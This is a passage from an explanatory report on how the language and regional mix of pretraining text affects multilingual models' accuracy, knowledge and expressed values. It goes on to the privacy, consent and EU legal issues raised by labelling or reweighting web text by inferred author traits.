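Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse in all of them, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. When Conneau and colleagues increased the number of languages from 7 to 100, average accuracy on XNLI fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. The first few additions had helped, and a wider model with 30 languages performed as well as the original model did with 7.

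Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect much more thoroughly, with 774 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text:

error = E + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of text in each language. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from the runs. As K increases, the second term grows because the languages share the model's limited capacity, and the third term shrinks slightly because text in one language helps the model learn others.

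By this formula, a model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much total text to cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them. Each language then has 2.74 / 4 = 69% as much text as before. Training compute depends on model size multiplied by the amount of text, so it rises to 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.8 times as much, nearly in proportion to the number of languages. The runs behind the formula gave every language an equal share of the text, so the formula doesn't directly describe a mix that is mostly English.

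Longpre and colleagues compared six languages and found that multilingual models needed more computation than single-language models to reach the same error, with the largest difference for English. They attribute this to English gaining less from other languages than those languages gain from English. In their tests of language pairs, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which English was one of only four languages out of 22 that worsened performance on the others overall. The two studies used different methods, and it is unclear which result would hold for the largest current models.

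Languages affect one another in training, so a developer can't predict the result of a new mix from each language's share alone. Longpre and colleagues therefore built a second formula that counts each amount of text in another language as a fraction of the same amount in the target language. On mixes left out of the fitting, the formula explained 82% of the variation in error. A developer could use a formula like this to estimate the effect of a speaker-based mix before paying to train on it.

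A recent open model shows how far the exponent rule has developed. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, trained a model for classification and search on 3 trillion tokens, taking most of the text from FineWeb-2. They changed the mix as training went on:

| Stage | Tokens | Languages | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 0.7 |
| Middle stage | 600 billion | 110 | 0.5 |
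| Final stage | 100 billion | 1,833 | 0.3 |

Saving the smallest languages for the end of training kept the number of repeats low and let the model build on related languages it had already been trained on, such as Icelandic in the case of Faroese. The researchers report that including these languages in the final stage roughly doubled performance on them. They ran that stage with three different language mixes, one focused on English, and merged the results for the larger of their two models, so its final stage has no single set of language shares.

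English made up 10% to 34% of the training text, depending on the stage. That is far more than in mT5, because the best filtered web text was available only in English. On GLUE, a set of English tests, the larger model scored 86.3, while ModernBERT, an English model with the same basic design, scored 87.4. The two models also differed in their training text, so the 1.1-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much including other languages lowered the English score.

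Commercial developers publish much less about their training mixes. Longpre and colleagues found only one report from a large laboratory that discussed multilingual scaling laws. That report was for Meta's Llama 3, and only 8% of the model's training tokens were not in English.

### Language shares compared with numbers of speakers

The XLM-R and mT5 teams chose their exponents based on test results, and Marone and colleagues designed their schedule to get the most from scarce text. Chung and colleagues also argue that near-equal shares are fairer because they treat each language as equally important. However, they question whether language is the right unit and leave methods that count each speaker equally to future work.

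They did measure how far mT5's mix was from one weighted by population. For each language, they divided its share of the training text by its share of the world's native speakers. The population weight is the inverse of this ratio, so a language with a ratio of 1/7 would need a weight of 7. The ratios ran from about 1/7 to more than 900, excluding Esperanto and Latin, which have almost no native speakers. The five most underrepresented languages were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, each with at least 50 million native speakers. European languages had much higher ratios than the rest. Odia, with 33 million native speakers in India, was not in the mix.

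The next table shows how each rule would divide a later version of mT5's corpus. The UniMax column assumes at most one pass over each language and about a trillion training tokens.

| Language | Characters (billions) | a = 1 | a = 0.3 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,396 | 46.6% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Chinese | 556 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Greek | 166 | 0.58% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 75 | 0.26% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
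| Marathi | 13 | 0.05% | 0.72% | 0.28% |
| Icelandic | 13 | 0.05% | 0.73% | 0.28% |
| Yoruba | 0.3 | under 0.01% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

With an exponent of 0.3, English gets close to its share of native speakers, about 5% of the world's people. This is a coincidence, since shares in the other rows do not follow speaker numbers. Marathi gets the same share as Icelandic under every rule, although it has more than 200 times as many native speakers. UniMax gives Greek as much text as Chinese and twice as much as Hindi. It also cuts Yoruba, already one of the most underrepresented languages, to about a twentieth of its share under the older rule.

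A developer could give some of these languages, but not others, a share of the training text equal to their speakers' share of the world's population. Hindi has roughly 340 million native speakers, about 4% of the population. Giving it 4% of a trillion-token corpus (about 4 trillion characters in total) would take just over two passes over the Hindi text. Yoruba has 50 million speakers, about 0.6% of the population, and reaching that share would take about 80 passes. Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for only about four passes.

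Labelling errors would distort such weights further. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in one version of mC4 were proper Marathi, and half were in other languages.

### Whether language shares affect what a model knows

Most of these tests measure how well a model handles a language, not whether it knows facts about the place where people speak it. In TyDi QA, for instance, the model gets a passage that contains the answer.

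*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates the two. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions, mostly about official statistics such as the fertility rate, and translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models each question in five languages, about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in turn. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models, judged the answers, including its own. The table shows average accuracy.

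| Language of the question | Nigeria | UK | US | Nigerian deficit, in points | Nigerian accuracy relative to UK and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% | 30 | 40% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17.5% | 44.9% | 44.2% | 27 | 39% |
| Hausa | 15.1% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 20 | 43% |
| Igbo | 13.2% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 21 | 39% |
| Yoruba | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 16 | 41% |

In all five languages, the models got about 40% as many answers right for Nigeria as for the other two countries. The absolute gap was smaller in Yoruba only because the models answered fewer questions of any kind correctly in that language.

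Difficulty writing answers in the Nigerian languages was not the main cause of the failures. When the researchers asked in a Nigerian language but requested the answer in English, average accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, also had little trouble with the languages themselves. They answered questions about Britain and America nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, yet no model got more than 31% of the questions about Nigeria right in any language. Two weaker models, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, gave about two-thirds fewer correct answers about Britain and America in the Nigerian languages than in English, so more text in these languages might help models like them.

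Part of the deficit may come from timing. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a 2024 survey whose final report appeared in 2025, possibly too late for some of the models to have trained on it. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on questions drawn from the 2006 census, but there were only three such questions.

The result also covers a narrow kind of fact. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. They suspect models miss the statistics because the figures are in tables inside PDF reports, while training corpora are mostly running prose. If so, giving more weight to Yoruba or Hausa web pages would not supply the missing figures. This is an inference, since the study compared finished models rather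 than different training mixes.

### Whether language shares affect expressed values

The link between language and values has even less direct support. To isolate it, a developer would need to train two models that differ only in how much of their training text is in each language, then ask both the same questions about values. The available studies compare finished models, which differ in many other ways.

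*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) summarises several studies of whether multilingual models reflect different cultures. Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model can handle many languages without representing many cultures. In another study, models aligned most closely with the values of English-speaking Western countries even when researchers asked them to represent other regions. A third found that six models built for Indian languages were no closer to Indian values than Western models were. These results suggest that training a model on a language is not enough to make it reflect the outlook of that language's speakers. One possible reason is that much of the added text is translated or covers subjects unrelated to values.

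Most such studies give a model questions from an international opinion survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country. This method is fragile. Shahid cites two papers in which reordering the answer options changed the measured agreement. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to agree when the list starts with "strongly agree" and to disagree when the list is reversed, so its answers could match one country in the first case and a different country in the second. Asking each question many times in varied orders and wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did with their voting-advice statements, reduces this problem, but it can't show that a forced choice on a survey predicts what the model writes when a user asks an open question.

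Shahid examined open conversations about the Middle East rather than answers to survey questions. The study compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a model built in Abu Dhabi and, according to Shahid, trained on some Arabic text. Another language model rated 280 conversations on seven kinds of bias, such as treating the region as a single culture, from 0 (absent) to 3 (shaping the whole answer). Falcon did worse despite its regional background, averaging 2.18 to GPT-4's 1.73.

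This is weak evidence about training text. No independent human raters checked the scores, and a rating model may find more fault with less fluent writing. Falcon is also a small model, so its higher score could reflect its size rather than its mix of languages.

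## Results of labelling or reweighting training text by region

Weighting text by language can't correct an imbalance between American and Indian authors who write in English, so researchers have tried two ways to account for region directly. One is to sample web text so that each country's share should be proportional to its population. The other is to label articles with their country of origin and leave the shares unchanged. Labelling has slightly improved models' ability to give different answers for different countries. The sampling experiment produced corpora but did not test whether they make a better model.

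### How well older models predicted English from different countries

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tested two families of open models from 2022, Facebook's OPT and the BigScience project's BLOOM. They collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports. To keep the topics similar, they built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "people", "money" and "school". This gave 86,186 samples of about 3,900 words each, from 130 countries.

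They then measured each model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on every sample. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They standardised the scores for each model, so 0 is the average over all samples and −1 is one standard deviation better than average.

| Country | OPT (2.7 billion parameters) | BLOOM (3 billion parameters) |
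|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Both models predicted American and British tweets best and did badly on tweets from much of South and Southeast Asia. Scores also varied within countries, with a standard deviation between places of 0.19 in the United Kingdom, 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia. A single weight for India would therefore treat well-predicted and badly predicted places alike.

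Largely the same places were hard for both model families to predict, with correlations in the upper 0.80s for all but the smallest BLOOM model. Dunn and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared skew towards certain populations. But the correlations could also be high because tweets from some places are harder for any model to predict, for instance if they mix English with Hindi or Tagalog words. The researchers acknowledge that perplexity can't separate unfamiliar grammar from unfamiliar place names.

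A country's score had no clear relationship with its population or its income per head. This does not show whether population weights would help, because a weight also depends on how much text the country supplied, which was not known for either model family. The test also can't show whether larger models treat countries more equally, because standardising each model's scores separately hides any overall narrowing of the gap between countries.

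### Corpora sampled by population

The most direct attempt to correct such a skew is older than the test. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, started from the 423-billion-word collection described earlier, which places pages by country-code domain. For each language, they calculated the share of the corpus that should come from each country:

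target share = (people × share online × language's share of the country's web text) / (the same product summed over all countries)

If Ireland has 5% of the world's English-speaking internet users by this measure, it should supply 5% of the English corpus. A program repeatedly found the country furthest above its target and removed 1,000 of its words, until the corpus had about one or two billion words. It never cut a country below one million words. The method only removes text, so it can't help a country that has too little. Twenty-four of the 48 languages had fewer than a billion words in total, and Dunn and Adams left those unbalanced.

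English was divided into three corpora because the formula would otherwise have allotted little text to countries such as the United States and Britain. The table compares the corpus for six mainly English-speaking countries with their approximate 2019 populations.

| Country | Share of the words | Share of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 25.0% | 1% |
| Canada | 25.0% | 8% |
| United States | 24.5% | 70% |
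| United Kingdom | 22.7% | 14% |
| New Zealand | 2.3% | 1% |
| Australia | 0.5% | 5% |

These shares are far from proportional to population. Ireland has more than 60 times as many words per person as the United States, and differences in internet access are far too small to explain that gap. A shortage of American text does not explain it either, because the researchers also released a separate American corpus of 1.07 billion words, twice what they included here.

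The Spanish corpus has the same problem. Sampling greatly reduced Spain's dominance, but Spain, Cuba, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru each ended up with about 9% of the words. Dunn and Adams describe these shares as reflecting the number of users of Spanish online, yet Mexico has about eleven times as many people as Cuba. The procedure seems to have evened out the shares of the countries with the most text.

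Some of the country labels are also doubtful. Colombia supplies 95 million words of the French corpus, five times as many as Algeria, probably because companies elsewhere use Colombia's .co ending in place of .com. Timor-Leste supplies 66 million words of Spanish. *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora* (Dunn, 2024) later tested ways of cleaning a slightly larger version of the collection, including a search for text unusual for its supposed location.

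To test whether balancing mattered, Dunn and Adams compared their corpora with existing web corpora built without regard to geography. They first compared word frequencies. The frequency ranks of English words correlated at 0.71 for the six countries above and at 0.61 for a group that included India, Singapore and Nigeria. This fits the view that ordinary web corpora are closer to American and British English.

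They also trained word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they found the ten words with the most similar vectors in each corpus and calculated the overlap:

overlap = words on both lists / different words on the two lists combined

For most languages the overlap was between 0.16 and 0.22, so only two or three of the ten neighbours were the same. Training word vectors twice never gives identical neighbours, but the researchers judged these differences too large for retraining alone to explain.

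But the differences don't follow geography. The group with India had an overlap of 0.21 with the ordinary web corpus, slightly more than the 0.19 for the group with the United States. Greek had an overlap of only 0.11, although nearly 99% of its text came from Greece and balancing could hardly have changed it. The corpora also differed in their crawls, cleaning and size. A fairer test would have compared balanced and unbalanced samples of the same collection and checked whether the new vectors worked better for people in the countries that gained text.

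### Putting the country before each article

Mukherjee and colleagues controlled their comparison much more tightly. They trained their MAPLE models on English news articles, each preceded by its web address, country and continent. They trained matching models with the same design, articles and amount of training, but without these labels. They trained 33 models from scratch, 10 with 500 million parameters and 23 with 1 billion (1B), and then two more with 3 billion (3B). Each model was trained on about 42 billion tokens.

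The main test uses 1,700 questions that have different answers in two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. The questions don't mention a country. The researchers ask each one twice, with a different country's labels in front each time, and a model passes if it prefers the correct answer both times. GPT-5.4 drafted the questions, and an automatic check compared the answers with web sources. Three people reviewed 50 of the questions, and a majority accepted 46.

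| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3B | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Both columns show results with the country stated at test time. Most of the ability to switch therefore comes from telling an ordinary model which country the question is about, and labelled training adds a little. Increasing the model size from 1B to 3B helped far more than the labels did. The researchers emphasise that the labels' benefit grew with size. It did in percentage points, but as a proportion of the unlabelled score it fell from 29% to 13%. They trained only one model for each setting, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of either gain.

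The paper reports larger gains elsewhere, such as 9.2 points in accuracy on these questions at 3B. Those figures compare a model that has labels in training and at test time with one that never has them. Much of the improvement must come from stating the country in the question.

The web address was the most useful label. On its own, it improved perplexity nearly as much as all three labels together, while country or continent alone helped less. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, and an address also identifies the news outlet. FineWeb already keeps the address of every page, so a developer using it would not need to infer a country before training, at least for text from identifiable outlets.

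MAPLE provides little evidence on how well inferred labels would work. The country of each article came with the news collection, so the experiment did not include errors from geoparsing or domain-based labelling. After training, the researchers corrupted the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the questions, and accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose. They did not train a model on wrong labels.

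### Leaving out a continent

Eight of the 1B models were trained on text from only three of the four continents, four with labels and four without. Leaving out any continent raised perplexity on that continent's news and on the combined test set, with or without labels. Labelling African news "Africa", for example, did not make up for a lack of African articles in training.

Leaving out American news did the least damage. When the researchers grouped test articles by how the model represented them, American articles fell mostly into the same groups as European ones, so the remaining text probably covered similar subjects. African news was harder to replace. Its articles mentioned few of the people, places and organisations that appeared in articles from other continents.

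Labels therefore can't replace missing text any more than population weights can.

Other MAPLE models were each trained on text from a single continent, the extreme case of reweighting, in which that continent's share is 100%. These models predicted news from their own continent better than news from the others. A model trained on all four continents with labels came close to them on each continent's news and did better on the combined test set. For predicting news text, labels can therefore provide much of the benefit of a regional corpus without discarding the other regions.

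### Conditioning compared with reweighting

The main argument for metadata conditioning is that it avoids choosing one set of weights for everybody. Suppose 80% of the text about school calendars comes from country A, where the year starts in September, and 20% comes from country B, where it starts in January. A model that learns these proportions will give September the following probability when nobody names a country:

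0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Before reweighting, a model that gives the most likely answer is always right for people in country A and wrong for people in country B. If the two countries have equal populations, reweighting gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the model can only guess, and half of all people get the right answer, as before. If B has the larger population, reweighting makes January, the right answer in B, the default. That is right for more people but wrong for everyone in A. A model that has learned to use country labels can be right for both countries if someone supplies the country.

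When no one gives the model a region label, it still has to use some default, and training with labels leaves that default unchanged. In one pair of MAPLE models tested on unlabelled news, the model trained with labels had a perplexity of 10.45 and the one trained without them had 9.97 (lower is better). The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no sign that labelled training improves the default. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found the same with artificial grammars, where labels in training reduced prediction error only when the model also had them at test time.

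A company could fill the gap by automatically adding the user's country to every question. This would help someone who asks when school starts, but a user in Kenya may be asking about a school in Canada. It is a worse solution for questions of opinion, because answering every user in India with the average Indian view ignores how much Indians disagree. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves warn against using geographic labels as a proxy for a person's identity or values.

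The two methods can also be combined, so that weights set the default and labels override it when the country is known. Conditioning on labels is better for facts that differ between countries. Weights matter more for open questions about values, where users seldom name a country and may not think the answer depends on one.

### Regional models and expressed values

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models built for India answer surveys more as Indians do, as they should if text from a region were enough to give a model that region's values. It compared six Indian models, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six general ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. One test used ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes. Another used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Two more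 tests covered customs, such as whether it is acceptable to eat with the left hand.

The Indian models matched Indian answers no better than the general ones did. An average American respondent's answers matched Indian values better than any of them. In some cases, regional training made a model's answers less Indian than those of the general model it started from. Prompts meant to bring out Indian views barely helped. The researchers also had 115 Indians write short texts with suggestions from an Indian model and a general one, and both kinds of suggestion made the writing more Western or more exotic.

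This is good evidence against assuming that a model built for a country will reflect that country's values. It is weaker evidence about reweighting, because some of the Indian models were general models further trained on Indian text, so most of their training text still came from the original corpus. Agarwal and colleagues blame a lack of culturally grounded text, especially in pretraining, but they did not test this by varying the pretraining text.

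By contrast, Shahid cites a study by Fenech-Borg and colleagues in which GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, each reflected the dominant norms of the country where it was built. Shahid suggests that origin matters only when the training text is largely separate from the Western web. That would explain both results, but so would differences in the later training that teaches a model how to answer.

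MAPLE's results on values are hard to interpret for a different reason. At 3B, labels raised accuracy on a test of national opinions by 8.4 points but made no difference on a second test based on the World Values Survey. The researchers also placed the models' survey answers on a two-dimensional map of national values. At 1B, the average distance from the requested country was 6.9 without labels and 1.4 with them. All these figures compare labels in both training and testing with no labels in either, so they don't isolate the effect of training. The unlabelled models' answers were also unlike those of any country, whereas the labelled models' answers averaged near the centre of the map. Moving to the centre brings a model closer to most countries without matching any one of them, and the requested country was among the three nearest in only 3 of 15 cases.

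How often a corpus mentions a culture affects what a model writes about it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had the open model OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from one of 110 cultures would eat or wear. They traced 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes to strong associations in the training text. Frequently mentioned cultures got more of these items, and some rarely mentioned ones got none. But the study counted mentions of a culture, not texts by its members. It also concerned food and clothing, which can change without a change in values.

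No published experiment appears to have reweighted pretraining text to match regional population shares and then measured the model's values. Recent work tends to change the prompt instead. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves the answers of four trained models towards that country's survey results.

A 1B MAPLE model took about five days to train on four graphics processors, and the same news collection could supply the text, so the resources required do not explain the gap. The table gives approximate weights for matching the collection's articles to the populations of the 18 countries it covers.

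| Continent | Articles | Share of articles | Share of people in the countries covered | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 7.5 million | 28% | 69% | 2.5 |
| Africa | 4 million | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| America | 10 million | 37% | 13% | 0.35 |
| Europe | 5.6 million | 21% | 2.5% | 0.12 |

No continent would need a weight above 2.5, and the country of each outlet is already recorded. Researchers would need several training runs with each mix to separate the effect of the weights from chance. They would also have to ask the questions without naming a country, because the weights are supposed to change the default answer.

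## Privacy, consent and the law on profiling authors

The labels in the MAPLE experiments gave a news outlet's country, which is public and describes no private person. But an age, religion or ethnic origin inferred from a blog describes someone who neither supplied it nor agreed to its use. Critics object to such labels even when they are accurate, and European law restricts several of them. Most safeguards label fewer pages or label them less precisely, which also makes the weights less accurate.

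### Facts the authors did not publish

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejected the kind of defence developers can offer when they infer traits only from text that is already public. In her account, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and moving it in a way that breaks those norms violates their privacy even if it was never secret. The developed version of the theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which it moves.

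Suppose a woman asks other gardeners on a forum how to move heavy pots after a hip operation. A classifier then labels her post "female, over 65". The label is still about her, but it concerns her age and sex, a program produced it, an AI company receives it, and she doesn't know it exists.

People may find it hard to prevent a model from inferring their traits from what they write. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts from which a language model could infer one of eight traits, such as income or place of birth. The participants did only slightly better than chance at judging which traits a model could infer. They then rewrote the texts to hide the trait, and succeeded in 28% of cases. They most often paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Replacing details with more general ones worked better. The texts were synthetic. Nearly three-quarters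 of the participants had at least a four-year degree, so the wider public might do worse. People who can't tell what a text reveals have hardly consented to the inference by publishing it.

The usual privacy measures in corpus building don't prevent trait inference. FineWeb's builders mask email addresses, but a mention of a hip operation stays in the text. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, treat inferring traits as a separate harm from memorising training text, and argue that researchers have neglected it. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy they reviewed from 2016 to 2025, 92% were about memorisation or the direct leaking of chats, and less than 8% were about three other problems, including trait inference.

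A developer could instead extract only what authors state about themselves, as Lucy and colleagues did. Authors at least chose to publish these facts, though for visitors to their sites. This approach loses most of the corpus, because only about a fifth of the sites in their collection gave a personal role. More than half of those sites gave one in arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. Few people work in these fields, so a developer could not use the sites to balance a corpus by occupation.

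Coarse regional labels are another option. A label such as "Western Africa" reveals little about an author because hundreds of millions of people live there. But most web addresses don't indicate a region, and regional weights can't correct imbalances in age, class or schooling.

### Reuse of the labels

A developer might list web addresses beside their authors' religion or ethnicity to give minority authors more influence, but others could use the same file for very different purposes. A government, for example, could use it to find a minority's websites and block them, or to trace their owners. The danger would be greatest for small, persecuted groups.

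One safeguard is to keep only group totals. The program labels a page, adds one to the group's count and discards the label. The totals are enough for an audit, but reweighting has to treat pages differently according to their group, which reveals the labels. If group B's pages have a weight of 3 and group A's have 0.78, anyone who sees the weights can tell how each page was labeled. If the developer resamples instead, anyone who sees the corpus can find B's pages by looking for the ones that appear most often. Giving every page on a site or in a region the same average weight would hide the labels, but would also move some of the extra weight to the wrong authors.

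Totals for small areas can also do harm. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson have documented that the US Census Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans in 1942, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast.

Differential privacy limits what a published total reveals about any one page. The program adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if that page were missing. Formally, a program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one page, and any set of results S:

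P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 1, the standard noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 pages, which is negligible for a group with 100,000 pages. Protecting an author who may have written 1,000 pages takes 1,000 times as much noise, or about 1,400 pages. That is still small for the large group, but larger than the entire count for a group with a few hundred pages.

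This noise hides authors from people who read the totals, but the developer still sees every label. To protect the labels themselves, the program could keep each one with a probability of 75% and otherwise swap it for the other group's. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 pages, of which group B wrote 100, the label B would then go to 75 pages by B and 225 by A. The correction for classifier errors still recovers the true share:

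(0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10

However, three-quarters of the pages labelled B are now by A, so most of the extra weight would go to the wrong group.

Developers can also apply differential privacy to training. The standard method limits how much any one text can change the model and then adds noise. The limit counteracts large population weights, which are meant to let a small group's texts change the model more. The method also reduces performance. Google reported that its 1-billion-parameter model VaultGemma (2025), trained this way, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

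### Wrong labels and imposed categories

A wrong label has little effect on the person it misdescribes if the developer keeps it private, since it only gives her page a weight of 0.78 instead of 3. The error is more serious if the developer publishes the labels and lists her website under a religion she doesn't practise. Using probabilities or the label "unknown" avoids some false statements about people but weakens the correction, as the 1,000-page example showed.

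A classifier that assumes there are only two genders has no correct label for a non-binary author, however good its training data. For *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition, which mostly works from images, and found that nearly all of it treated gender as binary and most treated it as unchanging. In *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (2017), Brian Larson argues that researchers should explain what they mean by gender and how they assigned it, and should use it only when their question requires it.

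Racial categories have similar problems and also differ between countries. The American category "Hispanic" has no equivalent in many censuses, and the French census does not record race or ethnicity, so a developer would have no official population share to match.

Adding categories to a classifier helps less than one might expect. In Canada's 2021 census, about 0.14% of people aged 15 and over were non-binary. Suppose they wrote the same share of a corpus, and a classifier found all of their pages but also gave the label to 1% of everyone else's. The share of correct labels would be:

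0.0014 / (0.0014 + 0.9986 × 0.01) = 12%

The category would then misdescribe about seven of every eight authors who received it.

Authors can avoid both problems by describing themselves. A developer could ask people to donate text and to volunteer whatever traits they wish, in their own words. The main drawback is that the donated corpus would be small. If a million people each donated 50,000 words, they would supply roughly 67 billion tokens, less than half a percent of FineWeb. People who donate may also differ from people who don't. Donated web pages would be more useful for measuring a classifier's error rates, which requires far fewer pages.

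### Communities that want to decide for themselves

Some communities claim the right to decide whether anyone collects their language. Māori data sovereignty is the principle that Māori should govern data about their people, language and lands. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, recorded volunteers to build speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the recordings so that their use would benefit Māori. After OpenAI released its speech model Whisper in 2022, people at Te Hiku objected that the company had trained it on Māori speech from the web without asking.

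Reweighting could make this worse by making more use of text that a community never offered. A developer who finds too little Māori text would raise its weight, but the community may prefer to build its own tools, or may not want a foreign company to sell a model that works in its language.

The developer could ask for consent first and accept a refusal, but this could leave the language with little or no text in the corpus. If the developer then gave the remaining text more weight, most of the added weight might go to pages about Māori written by other people. It is also unclear who can refuse. A Māori blogger may want her work included when a tribal organisation does not, and many languages have no organisation that could decide for their speakers.

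### Measuring unfairness without group labels

Some also argue that refusing to label people can hurt them. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners in algorithmic fairness or related fields. Many could not get the demographic data they needed to check their systems, because of privacy law, company policy or doubts about the data's quality. Not knowing who belongs to a group prevents a company from profiling its members, but also from finding out whether its system treats them worse.

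Deas and colleagues could discover only by labelling documents by dialect that C4's list of banned words removed documents labelled African American Language at a much higher rate than the rest. Without labels, the corpus builder could have defended the list by pointing out that the same rule applied to every page.

But this argument justifies much less labelling than reweighting requires. An audit needs only a random sample. To estimate a group's 10% share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and correct labels, the developer needs:

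1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 3,460 pages

Reweighting a corpus of a billion pages requires a label or a rule for each page. One can therefore consistently support audits for the reasons Andrus and colleagues give and oppose profiling every author.

### How EU law treats an inferred trait

The main privacy law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A lawyer would examine an inferred label roughly as follows:

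1. Is the author identifiable? The GDPR covers information about living people whom someone could identify by reasonably likely means. A byline is enough, and the page address that FineWeb keeps for each document often is too. Removing names from the text therefore doesn't settle the matter.
2. Does the label relate to the author? An inferred trait is personal data if it does, even if the inference is uncertain or wrong.
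3. Is the inference profiling? The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities exclude sorting people by a known age or sex just to get an overall count. A classifier that predicts an author's age goes further. Profiling is legal if it meets the GDPR's other requirements.
4. Is there a legal basis? Getting consent from every author is impractical, so the developer would probably rely on a "legitimate interest", which fails if the author's own interests override it. Authors also have a right to object.
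5. Is it special-category data? The GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A few other kinds of data are on the list, but age, sex, education and income are not.

The GDPR has stricter rules for automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. They probably don't apply to reweighting, because a text's training weight isn't used to make decisions about its author.

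The fifth step also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait only by inference. Case C-184/20, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his partner's name for publication on an official website. The court ruled that the name was special-category data because a reader could deduce his sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a developer can't avoid it by arguing that the classifier is often wrong.

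By this reasoning, a dialect label could count as data on ethnic origin. The case is strongest if the developer sets the weight of African American Language by the African American share of the population, because the label then stands for ethnicity. A label of English or Spanish reveals much less about ethnic origin. No court appears to have decided how the ruling applies to labels on a training corpus.

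Two exceptions might help a developer. One covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", such as a blogger's statement that she is Catholic. This exception is hard to extend to a religion that a program infers from someone's writing, because the writer published the text and not the conclusion. The Court of Justice took a similarly narrow view in 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

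The other exception covers research and statistics. It requires safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, so its scope varies between countries. The GDPR's preamble describes statistical results as aggregate data not used to make decisions about particular people. An audit that publishes only group totals fits this description well, while a commercial company that labels pages to train a product has a weaker claim to the exception.

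### The AI Act's permission to correct bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the conflict that Andrus and colleagues describe. Article 10(5) of the original act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

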